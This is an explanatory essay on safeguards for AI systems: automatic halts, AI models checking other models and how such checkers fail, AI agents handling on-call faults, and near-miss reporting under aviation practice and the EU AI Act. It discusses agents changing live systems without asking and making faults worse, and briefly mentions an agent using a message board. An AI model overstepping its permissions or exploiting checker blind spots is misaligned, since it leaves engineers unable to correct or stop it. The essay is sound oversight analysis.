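Some failures happen too fast for any person to catch, so engineers also build automatic checks. A market circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far too quickly. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The halt gives people time to find out what is happening. The Future Society recommends similar triggers for AI systems and says market circuit breakers show that automated safeguards can prevent harm from spreading.

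The evidence on trading halts in financial markets is mixed. Prices recovered in the Flash Crash after a five-second halt in futures trading, but Min and Borch report that earlier halts on the New York Stock Exchange had not calmed the market. Meanwhile, technical trouble there had sent many orders to Nasdaq, overwhelming that exchange's systems. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that ended trading early on two days in its first week. Regulators then suspended it, partly because traders seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. In March 2020, the US circuit breaker halted trading four times as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without these halts.

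An organisation can use limits more easily if it controls the whole system and can stop it safely. An insurer could freeze all automatic payments once the day's total passed a fixed amount, since a late payment rarely does much harm. The limit should apply to the total, not just to each agent, because the service agents that Ma and colleagues tested together often exceeded a company's cap. A hospital that used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first could not simply stop, so it would need staff who could take over from the AI.

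### A second model as a checker

A second AI model can examine far more work than people can. It may also turn a silent defect into a visible warning, which the programming experiment suggests people handle much better. F-Secure used a second detection program from another company in this way, but without performance figures it is impossible to say how much this helped.

One weakness of using models to check other models is that they share many errors, even when different companies make them. A checking model may also rely too much on its own tools. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines this problem in AI models that look for security flaws with the help of a code scanner. If the scanner reports no problem, the model may stop looking, as a person might. The paper tests remedies first developed for people, including having the model commit to an answer before it sees the scanner's result.

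A checking model can also raise too many false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and that the model flags 90 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the correct ones. It would flag 90 wrong decisions and 495 correct ones, so only about 15 percent of its warnings would be right. Staff might start to dismiss the warnings, as the Therac-25's operators did. A checking model helps most if staff have time to investigate its warnings, or if the organisation can tolerate holding every decision it flags.

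### AI agents as first responders

Software companies keep engineers on call to handle faults at any hour. Boris Tane, who founded a company to automate this work, argues in "On-Call is Now Theatre" that AI agents can already do most of it. An agent would investigate each alert, fix what it could, and wake an engineer only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence it had already collected. This would spare engineers many interrupted nights, and an agent can often start sooner than someone who has to wake up and log in.

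Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, accepts that AI agents will probably fix many problems but is concerned about the ones they cannot fix. To repair anything, an agent must be allowed to change the system without asking, and it may make a complicated fault worse before anyone intervenes. Engineers would then face both the original fault and the effects of the agent's attempts, perhaps while the agent was still making changes. He cites the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where automatic controls behaved unexpectedly and contributed to a disaster.

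Both could be right. Suppose a company has 1,000 faults a year and its engineers take half an hour to fix each one, for a total of 500 hours of disruption. If AI agents fix 950 of them in five minutes each but make the other 50 worse, so that those take four hours each, the total falls to about 280 hours, but the 50 faults last eight times as long as before. This would be better for a shopping site but worse for a hospital, where four hours of disruption could be dangerous.

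Neither Tane nor Hochstein gives figures for how often agents make faults worse. During the AWS outage of October 2025, automatic checks removed working equipment. This supports Hochstein's general point, but the checks were not AI agents.

Companies could reduce the danger by letting agents investigate freely but make only changes that engineers can easily reverse. They could also require an agent to stop and call an engineer after its first failed repair. Allspaw raises the slower problem that engineers who have always relied on an agent may never learn the system well enough to notice when the agent's summary omits an important detail. These engineers would still be on call, but they would be a much weaker backup. Regular practice without the agent would help, as constant training did on the aircraft carriers.

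### Learning from near misses

Aviation shows how an industry can learn from failures that people caught in time. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia as it approached Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. The memo about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant failed to reach Three Mile Island for a similar reason.

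In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes, and the FAA generally does not penalise unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system has given the industry warnings it would otherwise have missed. It is hard to say how many accidents the system prevented, because airlines also adopted other safety measures, such as devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reports also cannot show how often a mistake occurs.

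After a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, the FAA concluded that modern airlines were too complex for regulators to reliably find systemic flaws on their own. It now expects airlines to analyse data from their daily operations and deal with the risks they find, according to HKS Student Review's *Preventing Crashes*. The FAA still takes enforcement action against bad operators. An AI regulator that relied on companies to monitor themselves would need similar enforcement powers.

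Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can override or stop them. These people must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. Awareness is a modest safeguard, given how confident people were in the programming experiment. The power to stop a system is more useful, but people need enough time and information to use it.

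These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, the National Law Review reported. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. However, the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so companies don't have to report most near misses under these rules.

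The Future Society's report on serious AI incidents came out of a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025. It found several obstacles to learning from such incidents:

- The public mostly learns of incidents from journalists, social media and lawsuits.
- Definitions of an incident differ, and many leave out near misses.
- Many organisations have response plans that they have never tested, whereas aviation and nuclear power require regular exercises.
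- Confidentiality clauses often prevent the developer of a model and the company using it from sharing data, so neither can trace the cause of a failure.
- Government AI safety institutes have technical expertise but no power to enforce rules, while regulators with that power often lack the expertise.

These points had notable support at the meeting but were not a consensus. The report recommends that companies be required to report severe incidents and be able to report near misses voluntarily. It also suggests that a trusted intermediary remove identifying details before sharing reports with other companies. This resembles the aviation system and would address companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity better than a legal duty alone.

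People can report a near miss only if they recognise it as one. A United crew that has almost hit a mountain knows that something went wrong, but the OpenAI team that saw an agent using a message board in May 2026 had much less reason to think it had narrowly avoided an accident.
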